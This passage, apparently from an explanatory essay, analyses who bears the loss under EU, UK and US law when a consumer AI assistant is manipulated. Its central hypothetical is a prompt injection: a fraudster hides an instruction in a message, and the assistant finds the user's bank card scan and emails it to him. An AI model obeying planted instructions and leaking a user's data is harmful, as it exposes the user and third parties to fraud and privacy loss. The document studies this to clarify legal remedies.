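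The comparison with cars fails for different reasons. Drivers share one set of traffic rules, so a regulator can test whether a car follows them, but no common rule determines whether an assistant may tell Nora's landlord that she is away. The car also has to give her enough time to take over, whereas with an approval card she may have to judge an action she has no means of checking. Every car on the road must have insurance, but a hobbyist can install an agent without any and connect it to his friends' messages.

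### An agent sends bank details to a fraudster

Suppose Nora lives in the EU and has set her assistant to "always allow" reading files and sending email. A fraudster hides an instruction in a message. The assistant finds a scan of her bank card and sends it to the fraudster without asking, and he spends €2,000 at an online shop.

She is a private user, so she has not breached any deployer's duty under the AI Act, but the Act doesn't entitle her to compensation. The Product Liability Directive doesn't either, even if the assistant was clearly defective, because the leak is a breach of privacy and the €2,000 is a purely financial loss. She could have claimed under the Directive if the same hidden instruction had destroyed her photographs.

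The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may cover the leak. Nora could claim compensation from the maker if it was responsible for the processing and broke the law, for example through inadequate security. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a leak doesn't by itself prove inadequate security, but that the organisation responsible for the data has to prove its measures were appropriate. It also ruled that a person's fear that criminals will misuse her data can count as harm. The maker could reply that Nora decided what the assistant might read and send, so it wasn't responsible for this use of her data. It is uncertain how courts will divide that responsibility for consumer agents.

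Payment law gives her the best chance of recovering the €2,000. She didn't authorise the fraudster's purchase, so her bank should refund it, possibly minus €50. If the bank didn't ask for the extra authentication that EU law requires for most online payments, she should get everything back unless she acted fraudulently. The bank would mainly argue that she was grossly negligent in storing a scan of her card where an unsupervised assistant could find and send it. Gross negligence is a demanding standard, and a user who relied on the maker's ordinary settings has a good defence. The defence would be weaker for a user who had ignored a specific warning from her bank.

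Small changes in the facts can lead to different results:

| What happens | Law most likely to help | What Nora may have to bear |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster uses her card for €2,000 | Payment law | Usually up to €50, or all of it if she was grossly negligent |
| Her assistant pays him €2,000 itself | Uncertain, because she may have authorised the payment | Possibly the full €2,000 |
| He only keeps the card details | GDPR, if the maker broke it | Her time and worry, unless she can prove a claim |
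| The assistant also deletes her photographs | Product Liability Directive | A share that reflects her own fault |

The second row is the most troubling, because the same trick can cost Nora nothing or €2,000 depending on who confirms the payment. If she gave the assistant her card and confirmed the payment in her banking app, the bank will probably say she authorised it. UK banks must reimburse many victims who were tricked into making bank transfers, up to £85,000 with a possible deduction of £100, but it is unclear whether tricking someone's assistant counts. Under US debit card rules, if a customer gives another person her card or login details, that person's transfers generally don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop them. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a person under these rules.

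If the scan had shown her friend's card, the friend's bank would owe the friend a refund on the same terms. The bank's argument about gross negligence would be much weaker, because the friend never chose the assistant or its settings. The friend might also claim from the maker under the GDPR, or from Nora under national law if a court found that she had been careless with the scan. Data protection law doesn't normally apply to what a private person does with information at home, so Nora's liability would depend on how much care a court expects from someone who gives an assistant access to other people's details.
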